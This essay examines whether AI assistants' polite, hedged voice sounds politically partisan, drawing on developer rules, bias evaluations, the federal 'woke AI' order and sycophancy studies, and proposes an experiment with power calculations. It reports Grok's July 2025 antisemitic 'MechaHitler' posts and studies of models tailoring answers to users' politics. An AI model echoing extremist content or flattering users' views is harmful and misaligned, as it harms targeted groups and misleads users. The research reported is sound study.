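AI models sound different partly because their developers ask for different voices. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all published rules on how their models should handle politics, and since July 2025 the US government has had rules for the models it buys. Most of these rules concern content, such as which arguments an answer includes, but several specify features the assistant's voice should have, and a few restrict such features.

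### Anthropic's rules for Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. On political and social topics, Anthropic wants Claude to be fair and people across the political spectrum to see it as fair. The paragraph on these topics includes rules about both tone and content.

| What Anthropic asks of Claude by default | Tone or content |
|---|---|
| Engage respectfully with a wide range of perspectives | Tone |
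| Prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones where possible | Both, because a term can imply a claim |
| Generally avoid offering political opinions that nobody asked for | Both, because it limits what Claude argues and how personal it sounds |
| Lean towards balanced information, and represent several views where there is no consensus | Content |
| Make the best case for most viewpoints on request | Content |
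| Stay accurate and comprehensive on sensitive topics | Content |

Anthropic's rule on opinions asks Claude to hold back "in the same way that most professionals interacting with the public do". A pharmacist or a bank clerk seldom tells customers how to vote, and most customers probably don't take that silence as a political signal. But Anthropic has chosen a professional register, and a listener who associates professionals with Democrats could hear the voice as Democratic.

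Anthropic also limits hedging and deference to experts, two habits that Tjón says make AI sound like a technocrat. It wants Claude to base its confidence on the evidence, even when official scientific or government bodies take a different position, and to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. It considers deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy a breach of honesty, and wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". A model that followed these rules would hedge only to report real uncertainty.

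Claude's courtesy is easier to turn off than its balance on controversial topics. In Anthropic's examples, a user can ask for profanity or for harsh feedback without diplomatic softening. But Anthropic leaves it to operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, to turn off balanced perspectives, for example in a service for debate practice.

Written rules affect a model only if training or instructions apply them. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes "character training", in which the company rewards a model for answers that better match a written list of traits. One trait, written in Claude's voice, is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Another is to respect traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views.

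The first of these traits is almost a definition of a voice that isn't politically coded. Only listeners can settle whether Claude has it, but Anthropic did not ask people to guess Claude's politics in its published evaluation.

### Testing Claude with opposite requests

The evaluation instead used pairs of prompts that make the same kind of request from opposite sides, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. They covered nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and requests to evaluate evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the answers on three measures:

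- **Even-handedness** is whether both answers in a pair are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. Three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- **Opposing perspectives** is whether an answer acknowledges the other side, including through caveats and words such as "however".
- **Refusals** are answers in which the model declines to help.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, and Sonnet 4.5, the newest Claude in the test, 94%. Anthropic regards these four as about equal. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Claude, Grok and Llama were tested with their companies' system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation), but GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic has found that such prompts can noticeably change a model's even-handedness,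 so GPT-5 might have scored differently in ChatGPT. The companies have since released newer models.

The scores for opposing perspectives were much lower, at 46% for Opus 4.1, 35% for Sonnet 4.5, 34% for Grok 4 and 31% for Llama 4. This measure comes closest to rewarding the assistant voice, since a model can raise its score by adding qualifications. But a perfect score would not be ideal, because someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want it to include the other side's objections.

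Pairing prompts is a good way to catch uneven tone. If a model wrote warmly about one party's policy and curtly about the other's, the grader could see the difference. But the method can't detect a political association with the voice as a whole. If Claude is equally courteous and hedged in both answers, the pair can get full marks even if readers hear that manner as Democratic.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

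OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) gives more weight to voice. It notes that human bias includes how people communicate as well as what they believe, and that style can amplify a slant even when every fact is correct. The researchers wrote roughly 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, then graded the answers for five kinds of bias.

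| Kind of bias | What counts | Voice or content |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's political viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes | Voice |
| User escalation | Echoing and strengthening the political stance in the user's question | Both |
| Personal political expression | Presenting political opinions as the model's own | Mostly voice |
| Asymmetric coverage | Emphasising one legitimate view when the user has not asked for one side | Content |
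| Political refusals | Declining a political question without a valid reason | Content |

Personal expression is mostly a matter of voice because the same opinion can be acceptable if the model attributes it to someone else. For example, "The rich should pay more tax" would count as bias, but "Supporters of the plan say the rich should pay more tax" would not. The rule therefore encourages the impersonal phrasing typical of assistants.

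OpenAI allows a model to mirror the user's tone, provided that its reasoning, coverage and facts stay neutral. In practice, mirroring could be hard to distinguish from escalation. One charged question in the test asks why the United States is funding "racist border militarization" while children die seeking asylum. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* explains that the company does not want ChatGPT to reply "That's a deeply important question" and then deliver a one-sided attack. The opening phrase is ordinary courtesy, but after a question like that it can sound like siding with the user, and "That's a fair question" could have the same effect.

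When bias appeared, it was most often personal opinion, asymmetric coverage or escalation. Personal opinion and escalation are at least partly matters of voice. Invalidation was rare, which is some evidence against Tjón's suspicion that polite models quietly hold conservative users in contempt, though any grader would find it difficult to detect contempt in a polite response.

OpenAI scored bias from 0 to 1, with lower scores better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The reference answers that OpenAI created to illustrate objectivity also scored above zero.

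The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations are not about politics, so the rate among political answers must be higher. If 1% of responses were about politics and included all the biased ones, the upper limit for political answers would be 1%.

### Style rules that OpenAI retired

OpenAI used to specify its default voice in more detail. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, an earlier version of its rulebook had a section called "Be approachable", which set a "warm, empathetic, and helpful" conversational style. In October 2026 the company reorganised the rulebook around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents them as a guide to good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation.

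The new version drops most of the detailed style guidance. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that style should now adapt to what people prefer, while objectivity remains a stronger default. A user can ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, including a political one, but the model should not adopt one merely because it thinks the user would like it.

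Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, disputes that the deleted rules were about style. He objects that OpenAI also removed or played down "kindness", "love humanity" and "be curious", and argues that loving humanity is a value rather than a style. Levin and Tjón disagree in a similar way about AI's careful manner.

If the new rules work as intended, ChatGPT may eventually have no single voice for people to call liberal. A user who likes bluntness and a user who likes tact could get the same arguments in different words. Hedges make this difficult, because removing one can change the claim. Constantin (2026) also reports, in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, that OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Finding out how far the voice has changed therefore means checking ChatGPT's actual answers.

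### Grok's instructions and the July 2025 episode

xAI has gone furthest in asking for a voice that isn't polite. It began to publish Grok's system prompts in May 2025. In early July it added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as long as they were well substantiated. Another told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. Read literally, both are about content. The first permits certain claims and requires evidence for them, and does not ask for rudeness.

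On 8 July, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic remarks, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the line about politically incorrect claims, but in an apology four days later it mainly blamed other instructions, which it said had been active for about 16 hours. Those instructions were to tell it like it is, not to worry about offending politically correct people, and to reflect the tone and language of the post Grok was answering. xAI said they had led Grok to echo extremist posts in order to be engaging.

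By xAI's account, instructions about Grok's manner also changed what it claimed. That is plausible, since a model that imitates the tone of a hateful post is likely to reproduce some of the hate. But several instructions were active together, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. The episode is a reason not to assume that a developer can make an assistant blunter without changing what it says, but it does not show that every blunt assistant would behave this way.

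Later that month xAI changed the instructions for Grok 4 after users noticed that the model sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. It instructed Grok to rely on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The change applied to the content of Grok's answers and did not affect their blunt tone.

### Did a blunter voice change how readers heard Grok?

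Grok, which has a reputation for bluntness, offers a rough natural experiment. In the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall in late summer 2025, weeks after the July episode, readers placed Grok furthest left of the major models. If Americans rated AI answers as left-leaning because of the polite, measured voice, Grok should have seemed further to the right. Americans evidently can perceive an assistant's answers as left-wing even when it isn't known for being polite.

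The comparison is only suggestive, because the survey gave every model the same style instructions, which may have hidden Grok's blunt voice. If the researchers accessed Grok without xAI's system prompt, it also lacked its usual instructions. Grok also makes different arguments from its rivals, and these could have sounded left-wing enough to outweigh any tendency of bluntness to make it seem further right.

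Grok may not be much blunter when it comes to acknowledging opposing perspectives. With its own system prompt, Grok 4 did so in Anthropic's test about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Whether a model is rude about its subject doesn't determine whether it mentions the other side.

The survey by Stray and colleagues, which left each model closer to its normal manner, suggests the opposite. Of the five models, only Grok gave default answers that pleased conservatives and liberals almost equally. Its bluntness may have removed an advantage that polite answers have among liberals, but its arguments may also have differed from those of the other models. To separate the effect of voice from that of argument, researchers would have to compare different voices from the same model.

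### The federal rule against "woke AI"

President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. It applies to the large language models that federal agencies buy, and leaves consumer chatbots alone. The order sets two principles:

- **Truth-seeking** means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
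- **Ideological neutrality** means that a model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into its output unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

Neither principle mentions courtesy or tone, and the order's examples of bias are about content, such as an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. But the first principle requires models to acknowledge uncertainty, which takes hedges or similar phrasing, a feature of the assistant voice. So an administration that campaigns against "woke AI" has asked for some of the careful phrasing that critics on the right hear as progressive.

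In its December 2025 guidance, the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to obtain documents from vendors, including an acceptable use policy and a description of the model. Vendors must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. These requirements concern disclosure and set no standard for how polite or blunt a model should be.

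The order defines neutrality largely by what developers intend and disclose. A model could meet that definition and still sound partisan to many people, as long as nobody built the slant in on purpose. The definition is also itself politically slanted, since the only dogma it names is one that the American right opposes. A liberal user might reasonably doubt that a model built to satisfy it was neutral.

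The order gives companies that want federal customers a commercial reason to demonstrate neutrality. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its even-handedness results as the administration was intensifying its campaign. The commercial incentive is one reason to ask who produced such results.

### Companies that grade their own models

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded itself and its rivals in Anthropic's evaluation, and GPT-5 thinking graded OpenAI's models. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* raises the objection that the grader also learned from opinionated sources. A grader is likely to share the blind spots of the model it grades, especially if both are versions of the same system. It may grade the manner it was trained to use as neutral, much as Wade's Kansans heard the speakers who sounded least accented to them as fellow Kansans.

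Developers have practical reasons for using AI graders. Anthropic says that scoring thousands of prompts by hand would take too much work, and that models are more consistent than people. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of even-handedness judgements and with Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. OpenAI wants a measure that it can apply automatically to any model and track over time. Anthropic has also published its prompts and grading instructions, so sceptics can repeat the test with their own grader.

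Agreement between two models rules out crude favouritism by one company's grader, but both could make the same mistake. The lower agreement among people may be useful, because a study of perceived slant should measure whether Democrats and Republicans hear the same answer differently. A more consistent grader would hide that disagreement.

A polite tone can also mislead a grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts in which GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed even though one appeared helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. GPT-5 and the other grader differed most over Llama 4. If a capable AI model can score a polite evasion as a real answer, automatic scores may overrate the assistant voice in particular.

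Grok is the clearest case of a mismatch with public perception. Anthropic's grader rated Grok 4 near the top for even-handedness in the same year that American readers rated Grok furthest left. Both results can be right, because a model may help a Democrat and a Republican equally well when each asks for an argument, yet favour left-wing arguments when a neutral question lets it choose. Gemini did well by both standards, so the two kinds of test do not always conflict.

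In an article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Hall suggests that companies could ask users what they perceive and adjust their models accordingly, which might make the models more widely trusted. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) goes further and makes each side's approval part of the definition of neutrality. Neither company's evaluation has an equivalent step.

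But readers' judgements are an imperfect standard too. If a company adjusted its model until nobody complained, it might soften accurate statements that one side dislikes. Anthropic wants Claude to be "rightly seen as fair", which requires both that Claude treat people fairly and that people see it as fair. Its evaluation tests only whether the treatment is fair. Testing how people see it would require a panel of Democrats and Republicans, which would cost far more per answer than an AI grader.

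## What a neutral style could mean and how to test it

A developer who wants a neutral voice could mean at least four things, and a voice that is neutral in one sense may not be in another.

| Meaning | Test |
|---|---|
| The same tone whichever party a question concerns | Swap the parties in a question and compare the tone of the two answers |
| A tone that readers of all parties find equally distant from them | Ask readers from each party how far from their own politics the voice seems |
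| A tone matched to the user | Put one question to the assistant as users with different politics, and check that only the manner changes |
| A plain tone with few social markers | See how well readers can guess the writer's background |

The position paper *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* argues that complete neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable. It adds, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, that neutrality can be a matter of degree. A test of neutral style can therefore give a score instead of a pass or fail.

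### The same tone for both parties

An assistant that is cheerful about one party's senators and scolds the other's treats them unequally, whatever readers think. The main advantage of defining neutrality as equal treatment is that a tester can detect violations without surveying anyone. Developers already run paired tests of this kind.

The paired questions should be about comparable events. An assistant should sound more serious about a senator convicted of assault than about one who filed a form late, even if they belong to different parties.

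The result may also depend on who the model infers is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) had six models describe the person likely to be asking a multiple-choice political question. In 94% of 353 responses, they described a researcher, pollster or academic. When the prompt included nothing about the user, the models also reported 75% of the time that this person wanted to hear the answer Democrats prefer. Models' accounts of their own reasoning can be wrong, but a test that doesn't specify the user may mainly show how an assistant talks to academics.

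A more basic problem, which the developers' tests share, is that a voice can be consistent and still sound partisan.

### Equal distance from every reader

Under the second meaning, readers judge whether a style is neutral. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* includes a suitable measure, in which participants rated the political distance between themselves and a chatbot. They placed a chatbot designed to share their leaning closer than one designed to oppose it, but the ratings overlapped a good deal (Cliff's delta = 0.29, where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means none). If opposite leanings produce only this much difference, a change of tone alone would probably produce much less.

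An assistant could also achieve equal distance by annoying everyone equally. In the survey by Stray and colleagues, Grok's default answers pleased the two sides almost equally, as GPT's balanced answers did, but each side preferred the balanced ones. The researchers therefore define a neutral answer in two steps:

1. Discard any answer if another one would gain approval on one side without losing any on the other.
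2. From the answers that remain, choose the one with the smallest difference in approval between the sides.

GPT's balanced answers passed the first step on 17 of the 20 issues and were the final choice on 12. Grok's default answers passed the first step on only one issue. Raters judged each answer as a whole, but a developer could apply the same procedure to one answer written in several tones.

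Stray likens this standard to Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy, under which opponents try to agree that an article presents their views fairly, while still disagreeing with each other. The best argument for the standard is that people who disagree about politics benefit from having a source they all trust.

However, tone may not be the reason some readers feel distant. People with strong views often perceive even balanced news as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. In a study of a voting-advice chatbot, *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), each step to the right on the political scale multiplied a user's odds of perceiving bias by 1.32. If 20% of users at one point on the scale perceived bias, about 37% would perceive it three steps further right. The chatbot's content may have leaned left, or right-wing users may have already trusted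 AI less. If distrust was the cause, a developer could equalise the ratings only by tilting the voice to the right, and left-wing users could reasonably call that biased.

Someone also has to decide which groups count as sides. Stray would include positions that many people hold, but notes that constantly hedging the claim that the Earth is round would be tiresome.

### A tone matched to the user

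An assistant could instead speak to each user in a style that user likes. People often do this, and Walker and colleagues found that listeners trust speakers who use the language of the listeners' own side.

Faisal Feroz and Jonas Kunst's *Can AI Debias the News?* provides some evidence that matching can work. In the first experiment, an AI model replaced emotive words in MSNBC headlines with milder synonyms, but this had no effect on conservatives' trust. In the second, the model could rephrase whole headlines in "a conservative communication style". Conservatives found the rephrased headlines more trustworthy and complete, and liberals did not trust them less.

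But the second kind of edit changed content as well as style. One example the researchers gave the model turned "None of us are safe from a lawless White House" into "Concerns grow over unlawful actions by the current White House". This replaced a claim that everyone is in danger with a report that some people are worried. Conservatives may have trusted the revised headlines more partly because the claims in them were weaker.

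Users may not want a chatbot that matches their politics or dialect. When participants in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* could choose a chatbot, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning one, but only 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which speakers of African American English preferred chatbots that used mainstream English to chatbots that imitated their own variety.

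### Models that change their answers to suit the user

The most serious objection to matching is that models already change their answers, as well as their manner, when they learn about a user's politics. Törnberg and Schimmel gave their six models the 500 survey questions that most divided Democrats from Republicans. In some versions, a short statement of the asker's politics came before the question.

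| What the asker said | Share of questions on which the model's answer was closer to Democrats' answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing about politics | 70–77%, depending on the model |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

The researchers' main measure compares a model's answers with those of each party's supporters. On this measure, the models moved eight times as far towards the conservative as towards the progressive. The most likely explanation is that answers already close to the Democrats' had little room to move further left. This fits the finding that the models that leaned furthest left at the start also moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80), though six models are too few to settle it. The models replied with a single letter, so these changes were in the answers, not the tone.

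*Framing the Narrative* found that when a short biography identified the user as liberal or conservative, every model with enough usable answers moved towards the user's side. The gap between answers to liberals and to conservatives was large, ranging from 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale. Swapping a term in the user's question, such as "undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants", also reversed the side that a model supported in 16.9% of paired questions for models that anyone can download, and in 4.2% for closed commercial ones.

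In another experiment, models were more often persuaded by left-wing users than by radical-right ones, and more often toward progressive positions than conservative ones. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) had users of different political leanings argue for the same positions. Models adopted a progressive position 80.1% of the time when a left-wing user argued for it and 45.9% when a radical-right user did. For conservative positions, the figures were 37.0% and 10.8%, respectively.

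These results are compatible because stating an identity is different from making an argument. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately in 13 models. Models that moved more in response to a user's political identity tended to move less in response to a stated opinion (rank correlation of −0.76).

A user's identity sometimes influenced the models more than the opinion the user expressed. When a user described as a committed conservative expressed a left-leaning opinion, two of the models moved almost 7 points to the right on a scale from −10 to +10. The AI graders agreed less closely in this part of the experiment, so the exact figure is uncertain. But an assistant that matched its voice to a guess about the user's group could stereotype people in the same way.

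An answer tailored to a user's identity could lean towards one side while still looking fairly balanced. Fu and colleagues' graders flagged 18% of ordinary answers for ignoring trade-offs, compared with 30% of answers when the model knew only the user's identity and 38% when it knew only the user's opinion.

### The Princeton audit

Most of these experiments gave the model an explicit label or argument, which real users may never provide. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports a test run in the accounts of 160 ChatGPT users in the last days before the 2026 midterms. The users were in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension asked ChatGPT the same election questions four times in each account, twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models then rated the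 slant of each answer on a seven-point scale.

With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The gap between personalised and unpersonalised answers was also 0.12 standard deviations (about 0.1 points on the scale) larger than the gap between two unpersonalised answers. These shifts are small compared with those in the laboratory, and the analysis is preliminary.

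ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, and the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. A user could therefore receive a personalised slant that the usual measured tone would not reveal.

### When adapting tone becomes adapting the answer

An assistant has changed its answer, not just its tone, if two users would come away with different beliefs about the subject or about how certain the claims are. The table shows how this rule applies to some common adjustments.

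| What differs between two users' answers | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|
| One opens with "Happy to help" and the other gets straight to the point | No |
| One uses shorter sentences and simpler words | Not if every claim and qualification survives |
| One says "undocumented immigrants" and the other "illegal immigrants" | Often, because each term emphasises something different |
| One says that a tariff "raised prices" and the other that it "may have raised prices" | Yes, because the certainty differs |
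| One begins with the tariff's effect on prices and the other with its effect on factory jobs | Yes, if users learn a different order of importance |

A change in vocabulary often changes the subject matter too. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT accounts either liberal or conservative opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, without naming a party. They then asked eight questions on other topics. The conservative persona's answers used "economy" and "local" more, while the liberal persona's used "democracy" and "global" more. Those words refer to different concerns, so the answers differed in content as well as style. The study was small and used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced.

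To test a voice matched to each user, a tester could remove the greetings from the answers given to two users and ask independent readers to list the claims in each answer, how certain each claim sounds and how important it seems. A model's wording varies even when the user is the same, so the tester would also need two answers to the same user as a baseline, as in the Princeton audit.

### Why a plain voice still belongs to someone

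A plain voice would avoid slang, regional expressions, elaborate courtesy and anything else that suggests a type of person. The assistant would use it with everyone and would not need to guess who was asking. But people tend to mistake the speech of influential groups for speech with no social markers.

"Standard-language ideology" is linguists' term for the belief that one variety of a language is more correct or legitimate than the others. Smith and colleagues explain that "standard" American English is an idealised set of norms that doesn't match how any real community speaks. Those norms are associated with middle-class white men, who have held disproportionate power, and people define the standard largely by contrast with the speech of less powerful groups. A register can therefore seem neutral because its users have rarely had to think of it as belonging to their own group.

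Even aiming for plainness reflects a particular view of language. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026), which discusses AI and non-standard language, cites research linking standard language with progress, development and the future. It also traces standard-language ideology to the idea that the main purpose of language is "the effective and precise transmission of information". A user who expects conversation to show warmth or loyalty may find a purely informative voice cold. However, none of this work tests whether Americans associate standard English with a political party.

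Models often reply in standard English, whichever variety of English the user writes in. In one study that Smith and colleagues describe, responses to eight non-standard varieties contained at least 84% fewer features of the variety than the users' messages did. Native speakers also found these responses more condescending than responses to standard English. The responses differed in quality as well as register, so register may not have been the only reason they seemed condescending.

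In the dispute over the word "delve", people assigned a supposedly general AI style to a particular group. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, recounts that the investor Paul Graham called the word a sign that ChatGPT had written a text. Nigerians and others replied that they had learned such formal words at school. A Guardian article had blamed African workers who helped train the models for producing an AI that "writes slightly like an African".

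Ugwuanyi found that "delve into" was most frequent in several Asian varieties of English in a large collection of online news, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and not in those of Nigeria or Ghana. A news collection cannot fully test the Guardian's claim, which was about Nigerian business English, but the results do show that the word is not used only in Nigeria.

Rohit Aggarwal, a professor at the University of Utah, wondered whether ChatGPT's "overly polite language for emails" came from Nigerian trainers. Tjón attributes a similar politeness to progressive technocrats. If people can link similar styles to such different groups, a developer is unlikely to find a style that nobody links to any group. A plain voice can still be more neutral than others if readers' guesses about the writer vary widely and are seldom confident.

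### One set of claims in eight versions

An experiment could test equal distance and plainness together by changing a text's voice while keeping its claims the same. The texts could describe a school that moved its start time to 9 a.m. Each text would combine one wording from each row of this table, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions.

| Feature | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Courtesy | "Thanks for asking. I'm happy to explain." | "Fine. Here's your answer." |
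| Hedging | "It seems there may be an 80% chance that the later start helped pupils sleep longer." | "There is an 80% chance that the later start helped pupils sleep longer." |
| Support | "Sleep researchers at the state university reached this conclusion." | "Pupils slept 25 minutes longer on average after the change." |

Each reader would see one version chosen at random, rate how much they trust it, and then guess the author's party on a scale that allows "neither". The trust question should come first, so that thinking about parties does not influence the rating. The researchers would need to repeat the experiment with several subjects, including some that divide the parties, because readers might react to something specific to one text.

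Asking readers to guess a party reveals what the study is about. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, by Mummolo and Peterson, tested whether this matters by telling some participants the purpose of the research. Across five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants, the information did not change the results. Readers are therefore unlikely to adjust their guesses to please the researchers, but the question may still prompt a political guess they would not have made on their own.

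### Checking that readers find the same claims

The eight versions isolate the effect of voice only if readers think they make the same claims. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call the general requirement information equivalence, meaning that changing one detail must not change readers' beliefs about other relevant details. Their example is an experiment on whether people would support attacking a country. Readers told that the country is a democracy are also more likely to assume it is in Europe, so its location may explain their answers.

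Hedges and expert citations are the features most likely to break this rule. Dafoe and colleagues tested three remedies.

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask readers to think about the situation in the abstract | Did not work |
| State the background details | Worked for those details and closely related ones |
| Describe a situation in which chance determined the detail of interest | Tended to reduce all the unwanted differences, but raised other problems |

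The second remedy suits this experiment. All readers could see the same fact sheet before reading their version, listing the researchers' names, the 25-minute gain and the 80% estimate. This would make the experiment less realistic, since people usually ask an assistant about things they do not know.

The third remedy would defeat the purpose of the party question, because readers who believed that a lottery had chosen the author's style would have no reason to infer anything about the author from it. But giving an extra group the lottery explanation could help interpret the trust ratings. If that group still trusted the brusque version less, its members would probably be reacting to the brusqueness itself and not to any politics they had inferred from it.

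After reading, participants should answer questions that ought to get the same answers for every version, such as how likely the text says it is that the later start helped. Dafoe and colleagues call such checks placebo tests. Earlier experiments show why they are needed. When 87 Republicans and conservatives compared Feroz and Kunst's original headlines with versions that only replaced emotive words, they judged that the factual claims had changed in 24% of comparisons. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports that participants were less likely to perceive a chatbot's stance correctly when it disagreed with them, and suggests that the chatbot's respectful tone may have been the reason. If courtesy has that effect here, readers might judge the polite text closer to their own politics only because they misunderstood it.

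### Naming a human author

Researchers should tell half the readers that an AI assistant wrote the text and the other half that a named person did. If courtesy sounds liberal from a person but not from an assistant, readers are probably discounting the assistant's manners because they know a company chose them. An AI model has no party, so researchers could ask both groups which party the author sounds likely to support.

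The labels should reveal as little else as possible. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the strongest warning of bias came with a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman beside a politician from the reader's opposing party. Even the name "ChatGPT" could evoke such associations, so "an AI assistant" is a safer label. The human names should vary, because any one name may suggest a sex, age or ethnic group.

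### How many readers it would take

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists, which they call 80% power. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number of readers needed for each wording of a feature is:

**n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²**

Here *d* is the effect size in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the significance threshold, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. For an effect of 0.1, *n* is about 1,570 readers per wording, or 3,140 in all. If readers had to choose between two parties and split about evenly, an effect of 0.1 would mean that 55% guessed "Democrat" for one wording and 50% for the other.

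The experiment can test all three features with the same 3,140 readers, because each wording appears in four of the eight versions. About 393 readers would see each version, which is enough to detect a difference of 0.2 between the full assistant voice (courteous, hedged and citing experts) and its opposite. If each feature added 0.1, the two would differ by 0.3, and the experiment would have about a 99% chance of detecting that difference.

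Testing whether Democrats and Republicans react differently takes many more readers. Suppose that courtesy changes Democrats' guesses by 0.15 and Republicans' by 0.05, a difference of 0.1. Each party supplies only half the readers, which doubles the variance of its estimate, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. The experiment would therefore need four times as many readers, or 12,560.

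Opposite reactions are easier to detect. If readers project their own politics onto a polite author, courtesy might move Democrats' guesses by 0.1 towards "Democrat" and Republicans' by 0.1 towards "Republican". The difference would then be 0.2. Doubling an effect divides the number of readers needed by four, so 3,140 would be enough.

Comparing the effect of courtesy for AI and human authors also takes 12,560 readers if the difference is 0.1. Researchers would need 50,240 readers to find out whether that difference varies by party. They should decide beforehand which comparisons matter most.

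Having each reader rate several texts would reduce these numbers. Feroz and Kunst calculated that they needed only 170 participants, partly because each one rated ten headlines and partly because they were looking for a larger effect (0.25). But someone who reads a courteous text and then a brusque one may notice what the researchers are varying.

### What it takes to show that tone has no effect

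A result that is not statistically significant does not show that there is no effect. Mutz and Reeves's debate experiment, for example, was too small to rule out a modest effect.

Researchers need an equivalence test to support a claim of no effect. They choose bounds within which an effect would be too small to matter, such as −0.1 to +0.1, and then calculate a 90% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true effect. If the whole interval lies within the bounds, they can conclude that any effect is negligible by that standard.

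With 3,140 readers, the interval extends about 0.06 on either side of the estimate.

| Estimated effect of courtesy | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion with bounds of ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.04 to 0.08 | Any effect is negligible |
| 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.12 | Undecided: the effect is not statistically significant, but may be too large to ignore |

The researchers have to set the bounds before they see the data, because anyone can make a result look negligible by widening the bounds afterwards. The right bounds depend on who will use the result. A shift of 5 percentage points in readers' guesses may seem unimportant to a psychologist but not to a company with hundreds of millions of users. Halving the bounds to ±0.05 would quadruple the number of readers the study needs.

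If courtesy had no effect, a study with 3,140 readers would have about a 75% chance of showing that the effect lies within ±0.1. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,430 readers. Because opposite reactions among Democrats and Republicans could cancel out, the study should test whether the effect is negligible within each party as well as on average. That would take about 3,430 readers from each party, or 6,860 in all. The placebo tests need bounds too, since a non-significant difference in how readers understood the claims would not prove that they understood them in the same way.
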